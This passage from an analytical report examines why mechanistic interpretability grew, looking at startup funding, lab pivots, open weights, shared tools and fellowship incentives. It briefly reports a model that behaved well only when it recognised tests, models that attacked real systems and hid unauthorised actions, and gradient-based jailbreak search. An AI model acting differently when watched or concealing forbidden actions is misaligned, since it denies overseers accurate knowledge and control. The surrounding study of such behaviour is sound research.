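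The three rounds total about 20 times the roughly $10 million in philanthropic grants that were identifiably for interpretability. But not all of that money went to research that would show up in a count of papers. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* describes a commercial platform, work on training models and partnerships with organisations such as Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic, alongside foundational research. One of those projects used interpretability to find a new class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's disease in a biological model. Some of this work may draw biologists into the field, but it may also be too far from the usual topics of machine-learning conferences to be counted.

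Most of the money also came too late to explain the growth. Interpretability preprints doubled in 2024, when Goodfire had raised only its seed round, and its Series B closed about three months before the deadline for the 2026 workshop. Investors seem to have backed a field that was already growing fast. Goodfire also did not recruit mainly from outside the field. McGrath, its chief scientist, had led a research team at Google DeepMind, and the company said in its Series A announcement that its researchers had helped found mechanistic interpretability.

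By November 2026, OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for at least four times its February valuation, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. Goodfire reportedly turned the offer down because its founders thought the company could do more good on its own.

The two companies agreed to work together instead. On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI named Goodfire as one of four outside groups that would examine its models and safeguards from the inside. Goodfire's researchers are to monitor and debug training runs, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and to publish some of what they learn. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, says this looks a lot like contract work. That description is fair, and it makes the agreement more relevant here because it means a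 leading AI company has a practical use for interpretability. The agreement cannot have caused any of the growth measured so far, since the latest workshop deadline was in May.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, took a particular interest in Nick Cammarata's research during the talks, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. Cammarata co-wrote *Zoom In* and now works at Goodfire. His October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, disputes the main reason for using sparse autoencoders. The usual explanation for why a single neuron can have several unrelated meanings is superposition, the idea that a network short of neurons packs several concepts into each one. If so, researchers have to separate the concepts before they can study a circuit.

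Cammarata argues that they misread the evidence from InceptionV1, the image classifier in which the early circuits researchers found such neurons. Flaws in the network's design made its later layers overflow, and weak tools made the neurons there look more mixed than they were. He reports that with ordinary design improvements, and no change in size or training data, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in the last layer are easy to interpret. He calls this a working hypothesis, but if it also holds for language models, much of the research on sparse autoencoders was an attempt to separate features that were never badly mixed.

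### Google DeepMind's change of direction

A company's retreat from a topic is a better test of its influence than another success, because success tends to coincide with other things that help the field. Google DeepMind retreated twice in 2025. In March, its team deprioritized sparse autoencoders. In December, it announced that it had stopped aiming to reverse-engineer networks completely and would practise what it calls pragmatic interpretability. In this approach, researchers start from a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI, choose a task on which they can measure progress, and try the simplest methods first.

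Their main example came from Anthropic, which had tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour and found none. The model had become good at recognising tests and behaved well whenever it noticed one. Lindsey's team at Anthropic found a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponded to this recognition. When they subtracted it, the model showed misaligned behaviour about 8 per cent of the time. The researchers had derived the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better, despite years of work on them. Nanda used the case in the December 2025 talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* to argue that partial understanding and simple tools can be enough.

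Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, writes that Nanda thinks the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead. Nanda had a large following among newcomers, so his change of mind might have discouraged some of them. If the field's growth had depended on leading companies endorsing that vision, growth should have slowed.

Growth in mechanistic interpretability sped up. Submissions to the workshop rose from 320 in August 2025 to 801 in May 2026, and they still doubled if the surplus single-author papers are excluded. If submissions had grown only as fast as those to ICLR, there would have been about 460. Preprints also rose steeply in 2025, and most of that year came after the team pulled back from sparse autoencoders.

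This is good evidence against a strong version of the company account, in which the field needed Google DeepMind to keep pursuing its original aims. It is much weaker evidence against company influence in general.

One reason is that the team changed its aims but did not close. It kept publishing and urged researchers in companies and universities to adopt the pragmatic approach. That may have attracted people who found reverse-engineering too remote from practical problems. Nanda, Engels and colleagues say their new approach is broader than mechanistic interpretability, but the workshop accepts almost any research that uses a model's internal states. So submissions would not necessarily have fallen even if every researcher in the field had followed them.

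The effects may also take longer to appear. The March 2025 decision came about 14 months before the 2026 deadline, and the December announcement only five. Both intervals are shorter than the minimum of 1.4 years that Bettencourt and colleagues gave for publishing on a new idea. Interpretability projects can be quicker, but a doctoral student who began a thesis on sparse autoencoders in 2024 would not have dropped it at once, and papers from it would still have been appearing in 2026.

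Other companies had not retreated at the same time. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) for June includes a report from its fellowship programme that introduces a new variety of sparse autoencoder and calls the method a valuable tool. Outsiders who followed Anthropic's lead therefore had no reason to stop.

Some outsiders continued the ambitious programme for their own reasons. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, responded to the debate by releasing a set of tiny networks as a challenge to anyone who hopes to understand a model completely. In *AlgZoo*, Hilton (2026) says the largest one its researchers more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. They put substantial effort into understanding one with 432 and failed. Hilton thinks the field has spent too much effort on partly understanding enormous models and too little on fully understanding slightly complex ones. Google DeepMind's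 change of direction influenced the topic of this project by giving the researchers a position to argue against, but they did not copy the company.

Counting workshop submissions by topic would be a better test than counting the total. If outsiders follow Google DeepMind, the share of submissions about sparse autoencoders should have fallen after March 2025, and fallen most among authors with ties to the team. The workshop's totals do not separate topics, so growth in other areas could hide a decline in sparse autoencoder work.

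### Anthropic's change of direction

Anthropic announced a similar shift on 3 December 2026. For years its interpretability team had aimed to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team now gives more weight to research likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team also studies how models think at other levels of abstraction.

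The reasons come from what models can now do. Newer models solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the written reasoning may miss more of what goes wrong. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take, and investigators want to know what was happening inside the model when it did so. These problems are pressing for a company that has to decide whether to release a model.

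This should be a stronger test than Google DeepMind's shift, because Anthropic started the rush into sparse autoencoders and its methods are the ones others have copied. There is no result yet, because the workshop has not had a deadline since the announcement, and an effect on papers could take until 2028 to appear.

Even then, the evidence will be hard to interpret. Lindsey describes a shift over the past year, so no single date separates before from after. Some outsiders may have noticed the new emphasis in Anthropic's publications before the 2026 workshop. If university researchers also turn towards monitoring and investigating misbehaviour, they may simply be reacting to the same models as Anthropic. Google DeepMind gave similar reasons for its own shift a year earlier.

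Cammarata's essay may offer a clearer test of copying, because it promotes a topic that other companies have not adopted. If many more papers on individual neurons appear in 2027 while Anthropic and Google DeepMind focus on other topics, a change in the models would not explain the increase well, and outsiders would probably be following Goodfire. Whether there were increasing returns would then depend on whether those researchers learn more by studying neurons directly than their predecessors did with sparse autoencoders.

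## Testing the effect of open model weights

Outsiders can copy a company's interpretability research only if they have a model to try it on. Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to their best models through interfaces that take in text and return text, so outsiders can't study the computation in between. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model and inspect or alter them. According to this explanation, mechanistic interpretability could spread only where such models were available, and it grew quickly once companies released good ones.

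If open weights helped mechanistic interpretability grow, that growth should have followed the main releases. The releases should also have helped interpretability more than research that doesn't need weights.

### What researchers do with the weights

A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, its activations, and every layer updates that list. Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, has 32 layers and passes 4,096 numbers per token from each layer to the next. A text interface doesn't show these numbers, but someone who has the weights can run the model on their own computer and look at any step of the calculation.

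The simplest experiment is to record the activations and read them. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes an early method called the logit lens, which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist first tried on OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2020. A model normally converts only its last layer's activations into a prediction of the next token. The logit lens applies the same conversion to earlier layers, which gives an idea of what the model would have predicted if it had stopped there.

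A researcher can also replace an activation and then run the rest of the model. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) give an example with Llama 3.1 8B in *NNsight and NDIF*. They enter the words "The truth is the", set three neurons in a middle layer to 10 at the last token, and run the remaining layers as usual. The change inverts the meaning of the output, so the model may produce "lie" instead of "truth". This is evidence that the three neurons help cause the answer, and researchers could not have obtained it from the model's text alone.

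Recorded activations are also the raw material for probes and sparse autoencoders. To train a probe, a researcher runs the model on many labelled sentences, for example some in the past tense and some in the present, and fits the probe to the recorded activations. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels but many more activations. In its basic form, it turns a list of activations x into a longer list c, and then turns c back into an approximation of x:

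c = ReLU(Mx + b), x̂ = Dc + d

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts M, b, D and d to bring x̂ close to x while limiting how many entries of c are above zero. According to Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, most of the autoencoders trained on the company's Gemma 3 models have about 16,000 or 262,000 entries in c, of which 10 to 150 are above zero at a time.

None of this strictly requires a company to release its weights. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues built NDIF, a service that keeps large open models running on shared computers and carries out experiments researchers submit, and they argue that companies could offer something similar for closed models. Anyone can also train a small network to study. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small transformer that learned to add numbers on a clock face by an unexpected method, which researchers worked out only afterwards.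 But most people outside the companies have had to download a capable language model to study one.

### When the models arrived

The table sets the main releases beside the yearly count of interpretability preprints.

| Year | Open-weight releases | Interpretability preprints |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | BERT (Google) | – |
| 2019 | GPT-2 (OpenAI) | – |
| 2020 | – | about 34 |
| 2021 | GPT-Neo and GPT-J (EleutherAI) | 69 |
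| 2022 | GPT-NeoX-20B (EleutherAI) | 81 |
| 2023 | Llama (Meta), Pythia (EleutherAI) | 125 |
| 2024 | Gemma and Gemma 2, with the Gemma Scope autoencoders (Google) | 257 |
| 2025 | Gemma 3, with Gemma Scope 2 (Google); GPT-OSS (OpenAI) | 657 |
| 2026 | Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI) | – |

GPT-2 is the main difficulty for the idea that open weights made the field grow. Its weights were public in 2019, yet there were fewer than 100 preprints a year on mechanistic interpretability until 2023. Researchers didn't need a better model to find circuits, either. Two well-known studies found them in GPT-2 Small, the smallest version. One, published in 2022, examined how the model works out which person a sentence is about to name, and the other, published in 2023, examined how it judges that one number is greater than another. The weights had been available for years by then, so something else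 must have been missing, such as methods, software or people who wanted to do the work.

Part of the delay may be normal. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (Trišović, 2026) tracked the use of 62 language models across all kinds of research. Models from 2019 peaked in use about four years after release. At that pace, the use of GPT-2 would have peaked in about 2023, but interpretability preprints grew more than fivefold in the following two years. Later releases fit the growth better. Models from 2023 peaked after about 18 months, so Llama and Pythia should have had their greatest effect in the second half of 2024, when the field was growing very fast.

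BERT, an earlier language model, had a quicker effect. By 2020 researchers had written so much about its workings that the topic had a name, "BERTology". Barez and colleagues write that BERT and the transformer design increased both the need and the opportunity for interpretability research. NLP researchers were ready to study BERT because they were already training probes on older networks. GPT-2 came out only months after BERT, before the mechanistic community existed. Open weights seem to speed up research much more when people already have methods to use on them.

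The mechanistic community did not depend on open language models to get started, because Anthropic's researchers already had all the access they needed. They studied induction heads in models Anthropic had trained itself, some of them toy networks with only one or two attention layers. By 2021 they also had an internal system, Garçon, for inspecting and altering large models on remote computers.

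Open weights matter much more for the field's later size. Most people who submit to the workshop do not work for the companies that train the leading models. Without downloadable models, they would mostly have had to study toy networks or work on something else. But open weights had been available since 2019, so they cannot alone explain why growth accelerated in 2024, and either the models or the demand for them must also have changed.

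### Small models and better models

A defender of the explanation can reply that the quality of open models mattered more than their existence. GPT-2's writing becomes incoherent after a few sentences, and OpenAI never trained it to follow instructions or refuse requests. Nobody could use it to study why a chatbot refuses to help with a crime, or whether a model's written reasoning matches what happens inside it. Google DeepMind's interpretability team similarly says it moved its tools from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3 because it expects the newer models to allow the study of more complex behaviour.

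If quality drove the growth, researchers should have moved to better models as these became available. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues checked this in 184 papers from 2019 to 2024. They started with 411 works cited in a review of the field and removed those that had no experiments, came out before 2019, or covered only closed, custom-built or non-transformer models. They then recorded the largest model in each remaining paper. The count shows which open models researchers chose, but because of these exclusions it cannot show what share of interpretability research depends on open weights.

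Researchers mostly chose weak models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues measured ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 25 per cent. In 60.6 per cent of the papers since February 2023, the largest model scored below 40 per cent. The models studied were also falling further behind new releases in size. The median newly released model had 2.7 times as many parameters as the median model in the papers in 2019–2020, and 10.3 times as many by 2024.

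This weakens the quality argument more for the early part of the boom than for the later part, because the count ends before 2025, the year with the most preprints. The gap could also widen while the models in the papers improved, as long as new releases grew faster.

Some later papers use much better models that are still small. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) repeats an earlier study on GPT-2 Small and a Pythia model, then extends it to Llama 3.1 8B. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) uses Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models with 2 to 9 billion parameters to study why language models miscount the letters in words. These papers show what a researcher with modest equipment can now study, though two papers don't establish a trend. The second paper's experiments ran on a graphics card with 48 gigabytes of memory, and a 9-billion-parameter model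 takes up 18 gigabytes at the usual two bytes per parameter.

The best open models of 2026 are far too large to run on such equipment. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July. Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) reports that the model has 2.8 trillion parameters and ranked third in overall intelligence in tests by Artificial Analysis. At two bytes per parameter, it would need 5,600 gigabytes, or 117 of those graphics cards. Compressed to a quarter of that size, it would still need 30. People's Daily Online's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) reports that Kimi K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is now the largest open model in the world. Both models came out after the workshop's May deadline, so neither contributed to the growth measured so far.

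Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open models have been only four months behind the best closed ones on average. For most interpretability researchers, though, the relevant comparison is between the best models they could run on their own equipment in 2019 and in 2025. Those models improved enormously, which could well have attracted people to the field in 2024 and 2025. But better small models were also part of the general language-model boom, so their effect is hard to test separately from the effect of the boom.

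### Research that gained from the same releases

Open weights also helped research on topics other than interpretability. Casper, Ezell and colleagues point out in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that access to weights, activations and gradients also allows fine-tuning and stronger attacks. Gradients indicate how a small change to the input would affect the output, so someone trying to jailbreak a model (get it to ignore its safeguards) can use them to search automatically for text that works. Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on new examples, is much easier for people who can change the weights directly.

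The same overlap appears in newer funding. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in computing credits for safety research on open-weight models. Suggested topics include safeguards that survive later tampering and why training a model on one narrow harmful task can make it misbehave more widely. A researcher could do much of this by training models and testing their behaviour, without explaining any internal mechanism.

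These topics depend less on weights than interpretability does. Anyone with a text interface can try jailbreaks by hand, and some companies let customers fine-tune closed models. A major release of open weights should therefore have helped interpretability more than these topics. But in 2023, the year of Llama and Pythia, interpretability preprints grew much more slowly than those on security risks.

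Interpretability grew faster than language-model research in 2025, which would fit a delayed effect of the 2023 open-weight releases. The delay is plausible because newcomers had to learn how to work with a model's internals, whereas writing a jailbreak prompt takes almost no preparation. But open weights alone do not explain why interpretability grew faster than topics whose researchers had access to the same models.

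Language-model research as a whole also came to rely on open weights. In *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) searched 21 million scientific papers and found 157,446 that used language models in their research between January 2023 and June 2026. Among papers that used a single family of models, 80.9 per cent used GPT in 2023, so at most 19.1 per cent used a family with open weights. By 2026, 44.0 per cent did. Of the 2026 papers that used several families, 87.2 per cent included at least one with open weights.

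Subtracting the growth of language-model research has therefore already removed much of the effect of open weights. The only part left to subtract is the extra benefit that interpretability received compared with other language-model topics.

Much of the increase that Dunivin found also has little to do with studying a model's internals. Researchers at Chinese institutions wrote 24.8 per cent of the 2026 papers in the sample but accounted for 44.0 per cent of the increase, and they mostly chose Chinese models. A researcher may pick Qwen because it is cheap, good at Chinese or already familiar, and never study its internal activations.

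### Released weights and shared tools

Companies release weights for their own reasons. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) suggests that giving away Kimi K3 could help Moonshot spread the model further than its own limited computing capacity allows and compete with closed American systems. Meta and Google would probably have released Llama and Gemma even if mechanistic interpretability had stayed tiny, so these releases are outside causes of the field's growth, like grants or public interest in chatbots.

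Unlike open model weights, the tools that interpretability researchers build for one another belong to the increasing-returns explanation, because a larger field has more people to write and use them. One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether something would exist if the field had stayed small.

| Release | Made by | Without a growing field |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, Llama, Gemma, Kimi K3 | AI companies | Would still exist |
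| Pythia | EleutherAI, a non-profit that also does interpretability | Might exist in another form |
| TransformerLens, baukit, pyvene, NNsight | Interpretability researchers | Would probably not exist, or would be worse |
| Gemma Scope | Google DeepMind's interpretability team | Would probably not exist |

Pythia is hard to classify because EleutherAI designed it for research. It consists of 16 models, each with 154 snapshots taken during training so that researchers can study how a mechanism develops. Few companies would have a commercial reason to publish so many unfinished versions of a model, but people who study memorisation or bias also wanted them.

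TransformerLens, a library from 2022, is more clearly the field's own work. It lets researchers read or change the activations of GPT-style models at ready-made points, and both *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* and *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* use it. Such libraries mainly save programming time. When Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared four of them on Llama 3.1 8B, each took about a third of a second to swap activations, and TransformerLens took longest to load the model. Their own library, NNsight, reduced the code for changing the three neurons from six lines to three, which is convenient but hardly enough to make someone enter a field.

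A tool saves people more when they could not have afforded to make it themselves, as with sparse autoencoders. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) say in *Gemma Scope* that the cost of training a full set had limited research outside industry. Google DeepMind trained a full set for Gemma 2 and released it in August 2024. The second version, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), was a much bigger undertaking. Google DeepMind reports that it involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than a trillion parameters in total.

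If a set like Gemma Scope costs C to make and n researchers use it, the cost per user is C/n, which falls as the field grows. Copying the files costs almost nothing. This is one of the clearest sources of increasing returns in mechanistic interpretability. The timing also fits, because the first Gemma Scope came out a few months before the steep rise in preprints in 2025. People adopted the second version quickly too. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) draws on Gemma Scope 2 and appeared five months after that version's release.

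More use does not always mean better research. Google DeepMind's team had already deprioritised fundamental work on sparse autoencoders when it released Gemma Scope 2, but it hoped that others would find the tools useful. A free, well-documented set of autoencoders lets people answer questions they previously lacked the resources to study, but it can also keep them working on a method after its makers have lost confidence in it.

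Shared tools are also hard to attribute to a single cause. Google paid for Gemma Scope, and Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues thank the US National Science Foundation, Open Philanthropy and Manifund for supporting their work. The tools reached so many people only because the underlying models were open. Anthropic's Garçon had similar uses, but the company kept it private, so it could make only Anthropic's own researchers more productive.

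The field's own work can make an outside release more valuable, as it did with GPT-2. Goodfire, for example, tested circuit tracing on a mechanism that was already known, GPT-2 Small's circuit for judging which number is greater. Each explained circuit makes the model a better test case for later researchers, much as a century of research has made fruit flies useful to geneticists. This may be why interpretability researchers still used GPT-2 in 2025, six years after its release, even though Trišović found that individual language models were going out of use faster and faster in science generally.

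The models that interpretability papers study could help separate the effect of tools from the effect of open weights. In Dunivin's 2026 data, Qwen appears in 62.1 per cent of papers that use several model families and Gemma in only 14.6 per cent, although anyone can download either. If Gemma's share is much higher among interpretability papers, Gemma Scope is the most likely reason. The 801 submissions to the 2026 workshop would be a good place to check, since many must name the models they studied.

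## Testing the effect of career incentives

Open models and free tools let people do interpretability research, but people still had to choose it over other work. The career explanation is that they chose it because a newcomer could expect a quick first paper, a mentor to supervise it and a route to a well-paid job at an AI company. If so, these private rewards would have made the field grow whether or not newcomers made anyone else more productive.

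Mechanistic interpretability appeals to people early in their careers. Saphra and Wiegreffe quote Sasha Rush, a professor at Cornell Tech, who said in 2024 that researchers who had not yet started a PhD were most excited about it. In a July 2025 interview with Wiblin, Nanda estimated that the field had a couple of hundred people and said it probably attracted more than its share of newcomers to AI safety. He said this was because technically minded people find its puzzles hard to resist and because it has better teaching materials than newer topics. Good teaching materials make it easier to start a career in the field, but the puzzles would attract people even without the prospect of a job.

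### The training routes

A fellowship can give a newcomer a supervisor and a project within weeks, whereas a PhD takes years. Saphra and Wiegreffe call MATS a key point of entry for people from outside machine learning, and MATS ranks first among organisations in the conference-paper tracker. Its winter 2027 programme offers 12 weeks with a mentor, $6,400 a month, housing, meals and up to $16,000 a month for computing.

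Most of the application counts in the table come from MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, and the number of places for summer 2025 comes from Longterm Wiki. For summer 2026, the table gives the number of offers, from MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*

| MATS cohort | Applications | Places | Places per 100 applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2023–24 | 429 | 63 | 14.7 |
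| Summer 2024 | 1,184 | – | – |
| Winter 2024–25 | 878 | 77 | 8.8 |
| Summer 2025 | 1,454 | 98 | 6.7 |
| Winter 2025–26 | 1,296 | – | – |
| Summer 2026 | 2,203 | 126 | 5.7 |

MATS covers all of AI safety, and by its own count, interpretability's share of the programme has varied a lot. In summer 2023, a fifth of final projects were on mechanistic interpretability. The following winter, interpretability made up 44 per cent of scholars' research, or about 28 of 63 people, and MATS planned to reduce it to 35 per cent. By winter 2024–25, 18 of the 77 scholars (23 per cent) worked on it.

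A lack of interest did not cause this fall, since interpretability was still the most popular topic among applicants and would-be mentors in 2024. For the winter 2024–25 cohort, MATS accepted 7 of the 24 people who applied to mentor in interpretability (29 per cent), compared with half of those who applied in other areas.

MATS's *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* shows that interpretability mentors other than Nanda ranked 41 applicants in summer 2026, either for an offer or for the waiting list. Two thirds of all ranked applicants received an offer, so about 27 of the 41 probably got a place. Nanda takes about eight scholars every six months, which would bring the total to 35. Interpretability therefore had only slightly more places per cohort than in winter 2023–24. The number of first authors at the workshop rose about fivefold between 2024 and 2026, so MATS cannot have trained most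 of the newcomers, even though it moved to three cohorts a year in 2026.

Other programmes have added places. Anthropic has taken more than 200 fellows since early 2025, and over 65 per cent of them have published work from their fellowship. SPAR, another mentoring programme, listed 137 projects for spring 2026. Pivotal's *9 Weeks of Mentored AI Safety Research in London* says that most fellows complete a paper or report of 10 to 20 pages, and that about 70 per cent of recent fellows continued on funded extensions. All three cover several topics, so only some of these places were in interpretability.

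People who finish a fellowship often stay in AI safety. When MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, 49 per cent of the 72 respondents had a job or internship in AI alignment or control, and another 29 per cent were doing alignment research independently. In a later MATS survey, 39 of the 53 respondents from the sixth and seventh cohorts had published something since the programme, 19 of them at a leading conference. These figures are probably too high for alumni in general, because successful alumni are more likely to respond.

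### A newcomer's choice

AI control aims to prevent harm even from a misaligned model. It is a useful comparison for interpretability because it attracts similar people but, according to Nanda, has poorer teaching materials. The table compares the two options as of summer 2026. MATS groups control with oversight, so its figures cover both.

| | Interpretability | AI control | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
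| Months to a first paper | 4 | 6 | Assumed |
| Computing cost of the paper | $500 | $1,500 | Assumed |
| Chance of acceptance | 50% | 50% | Assumed |
| MATS mentors or mentor groups | 8 | 13 | MATS |
| Finalists who applied, per mentor or group | 76 | 48 | MATS |
| Share of those finalists whom a mentor ranked | 6.8% | 9.4% | MATS |

The assumptions favour interpretability for reasons that Nanda gave. Its experiments give quick feedback and do not require researchers to train a language model. Training a tool such as a sparse autoencoder takes a lot of computing power, but researchers can train it once and then reuse it with little more. The difference in computing needs matters mainly to people working alone, since MATS offers the same maximum computing budget on all its technical tracks.

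If a paper takes m months and a venue accepts it with probability p, the expected time per accepted paper is m/p, assuming that a rejected paper is worth nothing. That gives 4/0.5 = 8 months for interpretability and 6/0.5 = 12 months for control. Interpretability remains faster until its chance of acceptance falls below 4/12, or 33 per cent. This cut-off depends on the assumptions, but it shows that a quick first result can make up for a fairly crowded venue.

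In the fellowship figures, mentors ranked a finalist who applied in control about 1.4 times as often as one who applied in interpretability. Interpretability mentors were particularly likely to rank applicants with high scores for mathematics and research skills, so someone with a strong mathematical background might have had better odds in interpretability than the averages suggest. Nanda, whose own stream is not in these figures, told Wiblin that newcomers need a fluent grasp of basic linear algebra rather than a degree in advanced mathematics.

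Based on these numbers, someone working alone had reason to choose interpretability, while someone hoping for a MATS place had reason to choose control. Job prospects are harder to compare because MATS publishes its outcomes for all topics combined. The tracker found 657 conference papers on interpretability and 9 on control. A newcomer who wants to publish a conference paper therefore has many more examples to follow in interpretability, although the gap is partly due to how new control is.

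Many applicants did not make this choice. Of the 804 people who reached the final stage in summer 2026, 604 applied to at least one interpretability mentor and 699 to at least one mentor who tests models for dangerous capabilities, so at least 499 must have applied to both. Their topic depended on which mentor ranked them, so the number of mentors in each topic may have mattered more than the applicants' preferences. Garg's *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* similarly describes fellowship projects as bets by senior researchers. The number of interpretability projects in a fellowship may therefore reflect who its mentors are more than what newcomers want.

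### Entry while the odds fell

If career rewards attract people, growth should slow when those rewards become harder to get. The 2026 workshop had 801 submissions and about 200 places for posters at the venue, or one place for every four papers. The 2024 workshop had 143 submissions, which would all have fitted in 200 places. The chance of acceptance in 2026 was higher than one in four, because the organisers accepted some good papers as virtual posters when they ran out of room. A virtual poster still counts as a publication, but it gives a student less chance to meet future colleagues and employers.

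If an interpretability paper has a 25 per cent chance of a place at the venue, its expected time in the example rises from 8 to 16 months, longer than the 12 months for control. Yet submissions had grown 2.5-fold since the previous edition, and AI-written papers account for only part of that growth.

Places per 100 applications also fell at MATS, from 14.7 to 5.7 in two and a half years, while applications rose about fivefold. The starting figure comes from a separate report and may not be fully comparable, but the later cohorts show the same pattern. Applications for summer cohorts rose by 23 per cent in 2025 and by 52 per cent in 2026.

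A simple explanation is that trying became less work. In winter 2023–24, mentors generally set applicants demanding questions and tasks. For summer 2026, Dhan, writing on behalf of MATS, told applicants that the form would take only one or two hours. At two hours per application and a 5.7 per cent chance of an offer, applicants spend about 35 hours on forms for each offer. The stipend alone is now nearly $18,000, so applying is still worthwhile, even with the extra work that finalists do. AI tools may also have reduced the work needed to produce a paper. If a coding agent cuts that work from four months to two, the expected time to get a place is back to eight months even if each paper brings only a 25 per cent chance of one.

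Entrants may also be slow to respond to falling odds. Researchers who submitted in May 2026 could not have known they would be competing with 800 other papers, and many had chosen their topic a year or more earlier. If this delay is the main reason entry kept rising, submissions should slow at the next edition. The MATS figures give some reason to doubt this explanation, since applications rose steeply in summer 2026, after the odds had been falling for two years.

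### Jobs, papers and concern about AI risk

Newcomers may care less about a workshop place than about the job it could help them get. When MATS asked its winter 2023–24 scholars which organisations interested them, the top three were Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Papers matter to people who want such jobs because selectors look at publications. At the end of the summer 2023 programme, 75 per cent of scholars still considered their publication record an obstacle to a career in alignment. MATS (2026) recommends that its reviewers keep asking about publications, which it calls the most consistent signal across cohorts.

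Competition for jobs could explain why people submit more papers as acceptance gets harder. If rivals have two papers, a student with one may need another to keep up. The rise in repeat first authors at the workshop fits this explanation, although AI tools have also made it easier to write several papers.

The jobs are scarce. The leading companies employ roughly one interpretability researcher for every ten first authors at the 2026 workshop. Success stories encourage people to apply and may lead newcomers to overestimate their chances. *My MATS 11.0 Application Experience* describes how someone with no machine-learning experience on their résumé won a place with OpenAI's safety team, and recommends MATS as one of the best routes to a job in AI safety. Garg reports mostly failing so far to get short-term research posts in AI safety.

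Concern about AI risk is another possible motive. MATS asked its winter 2023–24 mentors to rate how committed their scholars were to reducing that risk. A score of 5 out of 10 meant a scholar might switch focus if the work became too inconvenient. The median score was 8, and 85 per cent of scholars scored at least 6. Of those who scored 5 or lower, 63 per cent had a mentor at a leading AI company, compared with 27 per cent of the rest. Career motives may therefore have been more common among people who chose company mentors, though MATS thinks those mentors probably also rated more strictly.

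Former MATS scholars said they would have taken part for an average of $2,160 a month, less than half the $4,800 that scholars received in winter 2023–24. About a third said they would have come for nothing. That winter, 15 people took Nanda's training course without a stipend. This doesn't rule out career motives, because people take unpaid internships to get better jobs later. The former scholars also gave their answers after they knew how useful the programme had been.

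Concern about AI risk explains why someone enters AI safety better than it explains why they choose interpretability. Nanda advised people with no strong preference to pick a more neglected topic. *AI Safety's Talent Pipeline is Over-optimised for Researchers* argues that almost all entry programmes are for researchers, even though research is not the most neglected career. In summer 2026, MATS made offers to 6.4 per cent of applicants for empirical research and 3.8 per cent of applicants for policy and strategy. Someone with a general worry about AI could easily end up in technical research because most of the places were there.

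All this evidence is about people who went through safety fellowships, but most recent safety papers have no confirmed link to a safety organisation or funder. Their authors are probably mostly students and academics for whom interpretability is one machine-learning topic among many. The career account may well fit them better than it fits MATS fellows, since they have less reason to choose a topic for its effect on AI risk. But no comparable survey has asked them why they chose interpretability.

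### Careers as an amplifier

The first mechanistic interpretability researchers could not have entered the field for most of these rewards, because in 2020 there was no MATS, no workshop and hardly any jobs outside OpenAI. The career path appeared as the field grew. Early researchers became mentors, enough people wrote papers to fill a workshop, and companies hired larger teams. Career incentives can therefore explain the field's continued growth much better than its beginning.

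Mentoring can amplify growth. In winter 2024–25, MATS had 7 interpretability mentors and 18 interpretability scholars, or about 2.6 scholars per mentor. If each mentor took part in four cohorts and one scholar in 20 later became a mentor, each mentor would produce 4 × 2.6 × 0.05, or about 0.5 new mentors, who would in turn produce others. One mentor who joined for an outside reason, such as a grant, would eventually lead to about two mentors in total, including the first. If one scholar in 10 became a mentor, each mentor would produce about one replacement, and the chain could continue without further outside causes.

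In practice, a shortage of money limits the chain before a shortage of mentors does. For winter 2024–25, 87 prospective mentors asked for 223 scholars, and MATS took 77 scholars. Another willing mentor adds nobody to the field unless someone pays for the scholars. Much of the growth through fellowships therefore depended on grants, so counting the two as separate causes would count the same people twice.

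Fellowships could also contribute to increasing returns if a larger field trained its newcomers better. The alumni survey gives mixed evidence. When respondents named what MATS had done for them, 32 mentioned research or technical skills, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a mentor's reference. Better skills and good collaborators can raise researchers' output, but a résumé or reference mainly helps them compete for jobs that others would otherwise have taken.

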